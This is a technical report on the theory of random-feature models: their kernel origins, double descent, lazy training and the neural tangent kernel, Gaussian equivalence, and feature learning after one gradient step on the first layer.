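# Random-feature models in the theory of feature learning, adversarial robustness and distribution shift

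## The random-feature model and the questions asked of it

A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. The prediction is a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, and training adjusts the weights in that sum.

Engineers first used the model as a fast substitute for kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms. Theorists took it up later because it shares some puzzling behaviour with large neural networks but is simple enough that its error on new data often has an exact formula. They use it to study what a network gains by learning its own features, why small, deliberate changes to an input make models fail, and how error changes when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. In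 work on feature learning, the model serves as a baseline because it is a network whose first layer is left untrained. In work on attacks and changing data, it is a small system in which theorists can calculate results that otherwise require experiments.

### The model and its fit

Let the input $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and let $N$ be the number of random features, also called the width. The model is

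$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\; a\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $W$ is an $N\times d$ matrix with independent standard normal entries, $a$ is the vector of $N$ output weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, applied to each coordinate separately. The most common choice is ReLU, $\sigma(u)=\max(u,0)$. The two square roots keep quantities at a stable scale as $d$ and $N$ grow. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. Other authors give every row of $W$ the same length, which matters little because the rows of a normal matrix already have length close to $\sqrt d$ when $d$ is large.

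To fit the model, collect $n$ training inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $y$. The features of all the training inputs form the $N\times n$ matrix $F=\sigma(WX/\sqrt d)$. Ridge regression then picks the $a$ that minimises

$$\left\|\,y - F^\top a/\sqrt N\,\right\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|^2,$$

where the ridge penalty $\lambda$ discourages large output weights. The expression is quadratic in $a$, so setting its gradient to zero gives the answer in one line:

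$$\hat a = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(\frac{FF^\top}{N}+\lambda I\right)^{-1} F y.$$

Training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and for positive $\lambda$ the solution does not depend on where training starts. "Ridgeless" regression is the limit $\lambda\to 0$. When $N$ exceeds $n$, many choices of $a$ fit the training data exactly, and the ridgeless solution is the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent started at $a=0$ also converges to this solution, and stopping it early has much the same effect as a positive $\lambda$.

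### Where the model came from

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training examples. This method is flexible but slow, because the table of similarities between training examples grows with the square of the number of examples. In 2007, a support vector machine, the best-known kernel machine, could take days to train on half a million examples.

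Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the kernel with an inner product between low-dimensional random vectors. For kernels that depend only on the difference $x-x'$, they drew random directions from the kernel's Fourier transform and used the sine and cosine of each projection as features. The expected inner product of two feature vectors equals the kernel. With $D$ random directions, the probability that the inner product differs from the kernel by more than $\varepsilon$ on a given pair of inputs is at most $2\exp(-D\varepsilon^2/2)$. The predictor is then fit by ridge regression on these features.

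On Adult, a classification dataset with 32,000 examples, this took 9 seconds and had an error rate of 14.9%, while an exact support vector machine took 7 minutes and had an error rate of 15.1%. On the larger Forest Cover dataset (522,000 examples), 5,000 sinusoids gave an error rate of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine. Random features built from randomly shifted grids also reached 2.2% there, in 25 minutes instead of the exact machine's 44 hours. So the type of random feature can matter a lot.

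The same idea runs in the other direction. Choose $\sigma$ first, and the model comes with a kernel of its own,

$$K_N(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W$. This is an average over random draws, so for fixed $d$ it settles down to its expected value $K$ as $N$ grows, and the fitted model turns into kernel ridge regression with $K$. For ReLU the limit has a closed form, which in the present scaling reads

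$$K(x,x')=\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi d}\big((\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi\big),$$

with $\varphi$ the angle between the two inputs.

### Double descent

In textbook statistics, $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and overfitting disappears in the limit. That limit describes modern networks poorly because they have more weights than training examples. Most exact results on random features concern the *proportional regime*, in which $d$, $n$ and $N$ all go to infinity while the ratios between them stay fixed. The number of examples per unknown then remains finite, so overfitting does not disappear in the limit.

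Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, computed the test error in this regime for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. As the model widens with the amount of data fixed, the ridgeless test error first falls and then rises, following the U-shape that textbooks predict. It diverges at $N=n$, the width at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, then falls again and continues to fall as the overparameterisation ratio $N/n$ increases. Researchers had already seen this shape, called double descent, in neural networks. Mei and Montanari's simulated errors, averaged over 20 runs, lie on the theoretical curve.

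The size of the fitted weights helps explain why error falls as the model gets bigger. Mei and Montanari tracked the penalty term, which is proportional to $\|a\|^2$ here. It grows until $N=n$, where the model has barely enough features to fit every label and can do so only with huge weights that nearly cancel. Beyond this point, the model can fit the labels exactly with smaller weights, so by this measure it gets simpler as it gets wider. A well-chosen ridge penalty keeps the weights small at every width. With the best $\lambda$ at each width, the peak in error disappears and error only falls as width increases.

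Ordinary linear regression also has a peak, at $d=n$, but theorists use random features for two reasons. First, the number of weights in linear regression equals the input dimension, so nobody can widen the model without also changing the data. In the random-feature model, $N$ can vary while $d$ stays fixed. Second, linear regression matches practice less well. Its lowest error occurs at a model size smaller than the one at the peak, unless the theorist deliberately adds a mismatch between model and data, and some positive ridge penalty always beats none. In the random-feature model, the lowest error occurs at very large width and the best penalty is sometimes zero, which is closer to what people see in practice.

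Mei and Montanari also report that both the variance (the scatter of the predictions) and the bias (the error of the average prediction) diverge at the peak, whereas in linear regression only the variance does. This difference depends partly on what the predictions are averaged over. Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, also average over the random weights and the training inputs, and point out that leaving these out counts some of the variance as bias. The total error peaks whichever average is used, even with noiseless labels.

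### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

Ordinary training moves both layers. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. Close to $\theta_0$ a network behaves like its linearised version,

$$\bar f(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in the weights though still nonlinear in $x$. Any smooth model follows its linearisation for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training *lazy* when it goes on doing so until the end, so that the training loss drops a long way while the weights hardly move.

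They traced laziness to the scale of the output more than to the number of weights. If a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels. Over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$, and the outputs of the real and linearised models differ by order $1/\alpha$. Wide two-layer networks become lazy because the usual factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front of the sum has this effect. With $1/N$ instead, the first layer keeps moving at any width.

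Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had described the same behaviour through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$, which controls how a training step on one input changes the prediction on another. The NTK is generally random at initialization and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it has a deterministic initial value, which depends on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights, and stays constant during training. Gradient descent on such a network therefore amounts to kernel regression with a kernel that does not depend on the training labels.

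For the two-layer network of this report's formula, differentiating with respect to each layer gives

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac1N\sum_i \sigma(u_i)\,\sigma(u_i') \;+\; \frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\,\frac1N\sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma'(u_i)\,\sigma'(u_i'),$$

with $u_i=w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d$, $u_i'=w_i\cdot x'/\sqrt d$, and $\sigma'$ the derivative of $\sigma$. The left-hand sum comes from moving the output weights, and it is just $K_N$, the kernel of the random-feature model. The right-hand sum comes from moving the first layer. Chizat and colleagues note that it too is a random-feature kernel, with $a_i\,\sigma'(u_i)\,x/\sqrt d$ as its features. A lazily trained two-layer network is therefore a random-feature model with a larger stock of fixed features. When only $a$ moves, the linearisation is exact at every width, because $f$ is already linear in $a$.

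### Three questions as formulas

Laziness makes "feature learning" a little slippery to define. In lazy training $W$ does move. Each neuron's response changes by an amount that shrinks with width, yet Jacot and colleagues stress that the small changes add up to a real change in the output. What stays the same is the set of features. So a useful test is whether training changes the features by an amount that survives at large width. If training takes $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, the network has learned features when

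$$\frac1N\left\|\sigma\!\left(\frac{(W+\Delta W)x}{\sqrt d}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\right)\right\|^2$$

does not go to zero as $N$ grows. In a random-feature model it is zero by construction, and the value of feature learning is the gap in test error between the two kinds of model.

For attacks the quantity of interest is the *adversarial risk*. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, define it as the expected error when an opponent may shift every test input by any vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$:

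$$\mathrm{AR}=\mathbb E\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2\right].$$

Their inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, so an $\varepsilon$ of order one is small relative to the input when $d$ is large. *Adversarial training* puts the same maximum inside the training loss, so the model fits worst-case versions of its training inputs, and the closed form for $\hat a$ no longer applies.

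*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays as it was. Tripuraneni and colleagues train on Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, test on Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma^*$, and let one hidden vector $\beta$ set the labels in both cases:

$$E_{\Sigma^*}=\mathbb E_{x\sim \mathcal N(0,\Sigma^*)}\left[\left(\frac{\beta\cdot x}{\sqrt d}-f(x)\right)^2\right].$$

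This is the in-distribution error when $\Sigma^*=\Sigma$ and the out-of-distribution error otherwise. The true relation here is assumed to be linear. Gaussian equivalence explains why this is only a mild restriction in the proportional regime, even for a theory of neural networks.

### Gaussian equivalence

All these calculations are difficult because of $\sigma$, which makes the random features nonlinear functions of the same input, so they depend on each other in complicated ways. Gaussian equivalence is the result that one may replace them with much simpler features and still get the right errors. For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, the construction is as follows.

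1. Look at one neuron's input, $u_i=w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d$. It is very nearly a standard normal variable, since $w_i$ has length close to $\sqrt d$.
2. Compute three numbers from the activation function, with $G$ standard normal: $\mu_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)]$, $\mu_1=\mathbb E[G\sigma(G)]$ and $\mu_2^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2$.
3. Split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder, $\sigma(u)=\mu_0+\mu_1u+\sigma_\perp(u)$. The remainder has mean zero, variance $\mu_2^2$, and no correlation with $u$.
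4. Compare the remainders of two different neurons. Their correlation is only of order $1/d$, because two random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular and the correlation goes with the square of their overlap. Treat them as independent, and replace the remainder by $\mu_2 z_i$, where the $z_i$ are fresh standard normal numbers unrelated to $x$.

The outcome is the substitution

$$\sigma(u_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_0+\mu_1\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\mu_2 z_i .$$

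For example, Hassani and Javanmard shift ReLU down so that its mean is zero, $\sigma(u)=\max(u,0)-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives $\mu_0=0$. Half of a standard normal variable's mean square comes from its positive values, so $\mu_1=1/2$. The mean square of the shifted function is $1/2-1/(2\pi)$. Subtracting $\mu_1^2=1/4$ and taking the square root gives $\mu_2=\sqrt{1/4-1/(2\pi)}\approx0.30$. Each ReLU feature thus acts like a random projection of the input multiplied by $1/2$, plus noise with standard deviation 0.30, and the linear part accounts for about 73% of its variance.

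Step 4 is a heuristic, but Mei and Montanari proved that for ridge regression the two models have the same limiting test error, under conditions that cover ReLU. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, extended the result to a broad class of smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss. Their proof replaces real features with Gaussian ones one training example at a time and bounds the accumulated change. It requires Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on the input through a single direction, and a smooth activation with $\sigma(-u)=-\sigma(u)$. The last condition excludes ReLU, but in Hu and Lu's ReLU simulations the errors of the real and Gaussian models are already very close at $d=200$ and $n=600$.

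### Only the linear part of a target is learnable

Put the substitution into the model, with $\mu_0=0$:

$$f(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt{Nd}}\,(W^\top a)\cdot x\;+\;\frac{\mu_2}{\sqrt N}\,a\cdot z .$$

For any choice of $a$, one term is a linear function of the input and the other is noise. The actual model is a nonlinear function of $x$, but in the proportional regime its nonlinear part is almost unrelated to the nonlinear part of the target and can be treated as random for prediction.

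Mei and Montanari's error formula makes the cost explicit. Suppose the target has a linear part of variance $F_1^2$ and a nonlinear part of variance $F_\star^2$, and the labels carry noise of variance $\tau^2$. (Their theorem takes the nonlinear part to be a random function with no preferred direction; their simulations suggest that fixed functions behave the same way.) The test error tends to

$$F_1^2\,\mathcal B+(F_\star^2+\tau^2)\,\mathcal V+F_\star^2,$$

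where the bias factor $\mathcal B$ and the variance factor $\mathcal V$ depend only on $N/d$, $n/d$, the ratio $\mu_1/\mu_2$ and the rescaled penalty. The nonlinear part hurts twice. It sits in the error as a floor that the model never gets below, and it disturbs the fit of the linear part exactly as label noise would.

They checked this with $d=100$ and $n=300$ on three targets: $x_1$ with label noise of variance 0.5, and the noiseless targets $x_1+(x_1^2-1)/2$ and $x_1+x_1x_2/\sqrt2$, whose nonlinear terms also have variance 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincide, so for a random-feature model of this size, a quadratic term has about the same effect on the error as label noise of equal variance.

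The noise term also acts as a regulariser. When the model is much wider than $n$ and $d$, the kernel matrix of the training data approaches $\mu_1^2X^\top X/d+\mu_2^2I$. Fitting the model is then equivalent to linear ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty $(\lambda+\mu_2^2)/\mu_1^2$. Even at $\lambda=0$ a penalty of $\mu_2^2/\mu_1^2$ remains, about 0.36 for ReLU. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation, and it explains why zero ridge is sometimes best. The optimal penalty for linear ridge regression is $1/\rho$, where $\rho=F_1^2/(F_\star^2+\tau^2)$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If $\rho$ is above $\mu_1^2/\mu_2^2$, roughly 2.75 for ReLU, the built-in penalty is already too large and adding ridge makes predictions worse. (Mei and Montanari's longer expression for the critical ratio reduces to this one.) The best $\lambda$ is then negative, a possibility that Tripuraneni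 and colleagues also note.

This also explains why Lee et al. and Tripuraneni et al. assume linear targets in their work on shifted data. Both reason that, in this regime, a nonlinear part of the target would only add noise.

Mei and Montanari cite earlier work showing that adding features does not bring the error below the floor $F_\star^2$ as long as $N$ stays below roughly $d^2$, however much data is available. More generally, learning polynomials of degree $k$ takes about $d^k$ features and about $d^k$ examples. For an input of 1,000 numbers, a random-feature model needs on the order of a million of each to learn a pattern like $x_1x_2$. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that Gaussian equivalence becomes unreliable at that scale for targets that depend on only a few directions.

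## Theory of feature learning: from fixed random weights to one training step

### What fixed features can learn, degree by degree

A polynomial of degree $k$ costs a random-feature model about $d^k$ features and $d^k$ examples. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They first gave the model unlimited data and limited only its width. If $N$ lies between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, with a small power of $d$ as a margin at both ends, the best random-feature model does exactly as well as the best polynomial of degree $\ell$. Write $P_{>\ell}f_*$ for the part of the target $f_*$ that no polynomial of degree $\ell$ can capture. Then

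$$\mathbb E\big[(f_*(x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\to\;\|P_{>\ell}f_*\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square over inputs. They then gave the model unlimited width and limited the data, and got the same formula with $n$ in place of $N$.

The result is plausible because there are roughly $d^\ell/\ell!$ independent polynomials of degree $\ell$ in $d$ variables, while the random features span an $N$-dimensional space chosen independently of the target. Until $N$ reaches that count, the space contains very little of any particular polynomial of degree $\ell$. The same count applies to $n$ because a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of $n$ similarity functions, one centred on each training input. Since the training inputs are random points on a sphere, this is also a random-feature model, with the training inputs as its first-layer weights. Ghorbani and colleagues use this substitution of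 inputs for weights to derive the lower bound for limited data from the one for limited width.

The bound for limited data applies to every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs. This includes the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth, so adding layers does not help such a network when it is lazily trained. With 1,000-dimensional inputs, it needs on the order of a billion examples to beat a constant guess on $x_1^3-3x_1$. At equal width, a two-layer network linearised in its first layer can fit polynomials one degree higher than random features can. But it has $d$ times as many trainable weights, and the advantage disappears when both models have the same number.

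Simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues show the failure at modest sizes. For $d$ between 20 and 100, random features did no better than a constant prediction when the target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. The linearised network learned this target but did no better than a constant prediction on a cubic one, $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$. They then used their knowledge of the cubic target to point every first-layer weight vector along a coordinate axis, with a random length, and again fitted only the output weights. Changing only the directions of the frozen first-layer weights brought the error well below that of the constant prediction.

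In practice both $n$ and $N$ are finite. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021, *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*) proved that the smaller of the two determines which degrees the model learns. Once $N$ exceeds $n$ by a small power, the model matches its infinitely wide limit, so more width makes no significant difference. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024, *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*) computed the exact error when $n$ and $N$ grow as any powers of $d$, and found that the double-descent peak at $N=n$ persists outside the proportional regime.

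These results assume inputs with no preferred directions. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that if the target depends mainly on a few known directions, drawing the random weights along those directions helps a great deal. The directions are usually not known in advance, so a network that trains its first layer has to learn them from the data.

### The cost of a single neuron

The simplest target with one hidden direction is a single neuron, $f_*(x)=\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$ with $w_*$ of length one. A two-layer network that learns its weights can represent it exactly with $N=1$. For a ReLU neuron, the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues implies that a fixed-feature model with $N$ between $d$ and $d^2$ has an error of at least 27% of the target's variance, even with unlimited data. This minimum falls to about 3% when $N$ is between $d^2$ and $d^3$. A fixed-feature model can therefore approximate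 a ReLU neuron fairly well, but it needs far more neurons than a network that learns its weights.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied how well random features can approximate a single ReLU neuron with a bias, $\max(w_*\cdot x+b_*,0)$, on Gaussian inputs. They proved that if a weighted sum of random features achieves a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then the number of features times the largest output weight must be exponential in the input dimension $d$. The bound holds for almost any features chosen independently of the target, including deep networks with random weights.

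They begin with an easier case in which both the features and the target are linear. With at most $d/2$ random directions, any combination of them misses a given unit vector $w_*$ by a squared distance of at least 1/4, with overwhelming probability, because $w_*$ has a large component outside their span. The nonlinear proof replaces the line with a wave:

1. Build a periodic, sine-like function $\psi$ from about $6d^2$ ReLU pieces.
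2. Point it in a random direction $w$ of length $d$. For any fixed function, the average squared correlation with $\psi(w\cdot x)$ is exponentially small in $d$, since the wave oscillates quickly and could point anywhere.
3. A combination of fixed features with moderate weights therefore cannot approximate the wave.
4. The wave is itself a sum of ReLU neurons that share one direction and differ in their biases. If the features could approximate each of these neurons, they could approximate the wave. So they must fail on at least one.

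The exponential lower bound depends on the size of the target's weights. In the theorems, $w_*$ has length $d^3$ and the bias can be as large as about $6d^4$, for an allowed error of 1/50. Yehudai and Shamir note that the weights can be shorter if the allowed error is smaller. For a weight vector of length one, the argument rules out only errors that shrink as a power of $d$, which is consistent with the 3% floor above. The theorem therefore concerns very precise approximation more than rough approximation.

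Several proofs that large networks train successfully rely on lazy training, so they cannot explain how networks learn functions that random features cannot express. Gradient descent does learn single ReLU neurons from Gaussian inputs, although most existing proofs cover only neurons without a bias.

### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

When $n$ and $N$ grow like $d^2$, random-feature models begin to learn quadratic patterns, and Gaussian equivalence needs extending. The natural extension replaces the features with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances, including those of the features' quadratic parts. In December 2025, Wen and colleagues showed exactly when this extension predicts the wrong errors.

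Their simplest example uses all quadratic polynomials of the input as features. Let $u$ be a hidden unit vector, $z=u\cdot x$, and let the target be $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. On new inputs, the ridge regression prediction behaves like

$$\alpha\,\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2}+s\,G,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the signal that the model has recovered, $G$ is a standard normal variable independent of $z$, and $s$ is the size of the error in all other directions. The Gaussian model has another normal variable in place of $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. The two have the same mean and variance but different shapes: $z^2-1$ is negative 68% of the time, and a centred normal variable only half the time. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, so it comes out right. A misclassification rate depends on how often the prediction has the wrong sign, so it comes out wrong.

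In simulations at $d=50$ and $n=1{,}250$, Wen and colleagues combined two training losses (squared and hinge) with two test losses (squared error and misclassification). The Gaussian model predicts the same errors for a target that depends on one direction as for a polynomial with random coefficients. For the one-direction target, the prediction was correct only when both losses were quadratic. For the polynomial, it was correct in all four cases. Such a polynomial is a sum of many small contributions from different directions, and is close to normally distributed.

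The conditional Gaussian equivalent model of Wen and colleagues corrects the Gaussian approximation by keeping the component of the features along the target as $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $z$ is a normal variable, and replacing only the rest with Gaussian noise. They proved that this model gives the right limiting training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets, with ReLU-type random features as well as plain polynomials. The correction is necessary in theories of classification at this scale, but not for ridge regression judged by squared error.

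### One gradient step on the first layer

The simplest way to let a network learn features is to train $W$ for a single step. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-stage procedure in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. The first stage starts with random $W$ and small random output weights $a$, each with variance $1/N$, and takes one gradient step on $W$ using $n$ examples while $a$ stays fixed. The second stage freezes $W$ and fits new output weights by ridge regression on $n$ fresh examples. This second stage is an ordinary random-feature fit, except that the features now depend on the first-stage examples.

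Divide the weights by $\sqrt d$, so that each neuron's weight vector $w_i/\sqrt d$ has length about one. With squared loss and step size $\eta$, the step adds $\eta g_i$ to this vector, where, with a factor of $\sqrt N$ absorbed into $\eta$,

$$g_i=\frac{a_i}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\big(y_j-f(x_j)\big)\,\sigma'(u_{ij})\,x_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\frac{w_i\cdot x_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

Three simplifications reduce this to almost nothing.

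1. The output weights start so small that the network's initial output is close to zero. Drop $f(x_j)$.
2. Replace the slope $\sigma'(u_{ij})$ by its average. For a standard normal $G$, integration by parts gives $\mathbb E[\sigma'(G)]=\mathbb E[G\sigma(G)]$, which is the coefficient $\mu_1$ from Gaussian equivalence.
3. What remains is $g_i\approx\mu_1a_i\,b$, with
$$b=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_jx_j .$$

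Every neuron moves along the same vector $b$, the average of label times input, by an amount proportional to its output weight. The updates for all neurons form the matrix $\mu_1ab^\top$, which has rank one. The part that the second simplification ignores is not small in total, but it varies across neurons and examples, so it is spread thinly over many directions. Ba and colleagues proved that the largest singular value of this ignored part is smaller than that of the full gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

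### How well the step finds a hidden direction

Suppose the labels depend on one hidden direction, with $z=u\cdot x$ and

$$y=z+\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The linear and quadratic parts each have variance 1, so the error floor for random features in the proportional regime is 1.

To see where $b$ points, split it into its component along $u$ and the rest. The component along $u$ averages $y_jz_j$, and

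$$\mathbb E[yz]=\mathbb E[z^2]+\frac{\mathbb E[z^3-z]}{\sqrt2}=1 .$$

In any direction perpendicular to $u$, the average has mean zero and variance $\mathbb E[y^2]/n=2/n$. There are about $d$ such directions, so together they contribute a squared length of about $2d/n$. The squared cosine of the angle between $b$ and $u$ is therefore

$$\cos^2\theta\approx\frac{1}{1+2d/n}.$$

One training step on a modest amount of data finds most of the hidden direction $u$. The cosine with $u$ is 0.58 with as many examples as input dimensions ($n=d$), 0.82 at $n=4d$, and 0.91 at $n=10d$. For comparison, a random vector in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with $u$.

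For general targets of one hidden direction, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the formula

$$\cos^2\theta\to\frac{c_1^2}{c_1^2+(d/n)\,\mathbb E[y^2]},\qquad c_1=\mathbb E[zy].$$

Label noise and the quadratic part of the target both enter only through $\mathbb E[y^2]$. The training step recovers the direction from the linear part of the target, and everything else in the labels makes that recovery harder.

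If the target has no linear part, for example $y=z^2-1$, then $c_1=\mathbb E[z^3-z]=0$. The target still depends on $u$ as strongly as before, but $b$ is now an average of vectors with mean zero, so it does not tend to point along $u$. More data shortens $b$ without turning it towards $u$, so the step gives no benefit as long as $n$ is proportional to $d$.

With much more data, the part of the gradient that the second simplification discarded becomes useful. The slope of a ReLU neuron is correlated with the neuron's input, so the gradient has a further term proportional to $\mathbb E[y\,xx^\top]\,w_i/\sqrt d$. For $y=z^2-1$ this expression equals $2u\,(u\cdot w_i)/\sqrt d$, which points along $u$ and has length of order $1/\sqrt d$, because a random neuron's overlap with $u$ is of that order. The sampling noise has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the signal exceeds it once $n$ is well above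 $d^2$.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) builds on this term and proves that the resulting features can efficiently represent polynomials of any fixed degree $p$ on the hidden subspace. Finding the directions this way takes as much data as a kernel needs to learn a generic quadratic, but each degree above two no longer multiplies the data requirement by another factor of $d$.

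### Small steps and large steps

Ba and colleagues found that a training step can point the weights in a good direction and still leave the model linear in that direction, depending on the size of the step. In the proportional regime, they compared a step size $\eta$ of order one, which moves each neuron by about $1/\sqrt N$ of its length, with one of order $\sqrt N$, which moves each neuron by a distance comparable to its length.

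The small step shifts all the neurons along $b$, and the shifts can add up to a *spike*, one singular value of $W$ that stands apart from the rest. The spike appears once $\mu_1\eta\|b\|$ exceeds $(N/d)^{1/4}$, and beyond that threshold its direction aligns better with the target as $\eta$ grows. Below the threshold, noise in the initial weights hides the shift.

Ba and colleagues proved that, in the limit, a small step followed by ridge regression never does worse than the untrained features, and does strictly better whenever $c_1$ and $\mu_1$ are nonzero, even with few examples. But the neurons remain almost perpendicular, so Gaussian equivalence still holds and the model is effectively linear. It cannot beat the best linear function of the input, and in the worked example its error stays above 1. The same restriction applies after any fixed number of small steps, if the activation function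 is odd and the ridge regression uses fresh data. The gain also shrinks to zero as the network gets wider and $N/d$ grows.

A large step breaks the linear barrier for some targets. After it, neuron $i$ receives its old random input plus a shift proportional to $\sqrt N a_i\,(b\cdot x)$. The numbers $\sqrt N a_i$ are standard normal, so different neurons get shifts of different strengths. Consider the neurons whose shift is close to $\kappa z$ for some chosen $\kappa$. Averaging their outputs removes the random part and leaves a smooth function of the hidden direction,

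$$h_\kappa(z)=\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[\sigma(\kappa z+\xi)\big],$$

with $\xi$ standard normal. Ridge regression can find this average, or something nearly as good. If both the activation and the target are the error function (erf), averaging over $\xi$ gives $\operatorname{erf}(\kappa z/\sqrt3)$, and choosing $\kappa=\sqrt3$ recovers the target exactly. In that case Ba and colleagues showed that the error is at most of order $d/n$. Every random-feature and rotation-invariant kernel model in their comparison has an error floor there that does not fall with $n/d$.

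The result for large steps is a loose upper bound. Let $\tau$ be the smallest mean squared distance between the target and $h_\kappa$ over all $\kappa$. The error is at most $10\tau$ plus terms that vanish as $n/d$ grows. This guarantees an advantage over linear models only when $10\tau$ is smaller than the nonlinear part of the target. Ba and colleagues prove an advantage when the network's activation and the target's nonlinearity are both erf or both tanh. They say that in general a good representation probably takes more than one step, even for a target with one hidden direction.

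### One spike for each polynomial

Moniri and colleagues covered the range between small and large steps by letting the step size grow as $\eta\approx n^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2. They analyzed the matrix of features, $\sigma$ applied to the new neuron inputs, because the ridge regression is fit on these features.

After the step, the shift in neuron $i$'s input on a new example $x$ is about $\eta\mu_1a_i(b\cdot x)$. Expand the activation function in powers of the shift. The term of order $k$ adds a rank-one matrix to the features, with entries proportional to $\eta^k a_i^k(b\cdot x)^k$. It carries the polynomial $(b\cdot x)^k$ from one example to the next. Since $a_i$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, the entries have size $(\eta/\sqrt N)^k$, and a rank-one matrix with $n\times N$ entries of that size has a singular value of about $\sqrt{nN}\,(\eta/\sqrt N)^k$. The untrained features have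 singular values up to order $\sqrt n$. So the polynomial of degree $k$ stands out as a separate spike when

$$\eta\gg N^{(k-1)/(2k)} .$$

The linear spike appears as soon as the step size $\eta$ grows at all. The quadratic spike requires $\eta$ above $n^{1/4}$, the cubic above $n^{1/3}$, and the fourth-degree above $n^{3/8}$. ($N$ and $n$ are interchangeable here because they grow together.) As $\alpha$ approaches 1/2, the number of spikes grows without limit.

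Moniri and colleagues proved that the trained features have the same limiting errors as the untrained features plus these spikes, and then calculated how much each spike helps. Write $c_2=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(z^2-1)y]$ for the strength of the quadratic part. In terms of the angle $\theta$ above, their formula for the drop in test error with two spikes becomes

$$\Gamma_1\,c_1^2\cos^2\theta+\Gamma_2\,c_2^2\cos^4\theta ,$$

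where $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ do not depend on the target. With one spike, only the first term is present and the model gains nothing from the nonlinear part of the target. The fourth power has a simple origin. If two directions have cosine $\cos\theta$, the linear functions along them have correlation $\cos\theta$, and the centred quadratics have correlation $\cos^2\theta$. Squaring the correlations gives the two factors. In the worked example, the quadratic factor $\cos^4\theta$ is only 1/9 at $n=d$ but 4/9 at $n=4d$, so a poorly estimated direction hurts the learning of curvature more than the learning of slope. If $c_1=0$, both terms vanish.

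The simulations used the worked example's target, with shifted ReLU, $d=300$, $n=1{,}000$ and $N=500$. Moniri and colleagues also trained on the linear target $z$ with label noise of variance 1, which gives the same value of $\cos\theta$. As the step size increased, the errors for the two targets fell together until $\eta$ reached about $n^{1/4}$. Between $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1/3}$ they separated, and the quadratic target's error fell further. This matches the theory, though at $n=1{,}000$ the thresholds are only 5.6 and 10. In theory the error changes abruptly at each threshold, but at realistic sizes the changes are gradual and overlap.

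### The spiked random-feature model

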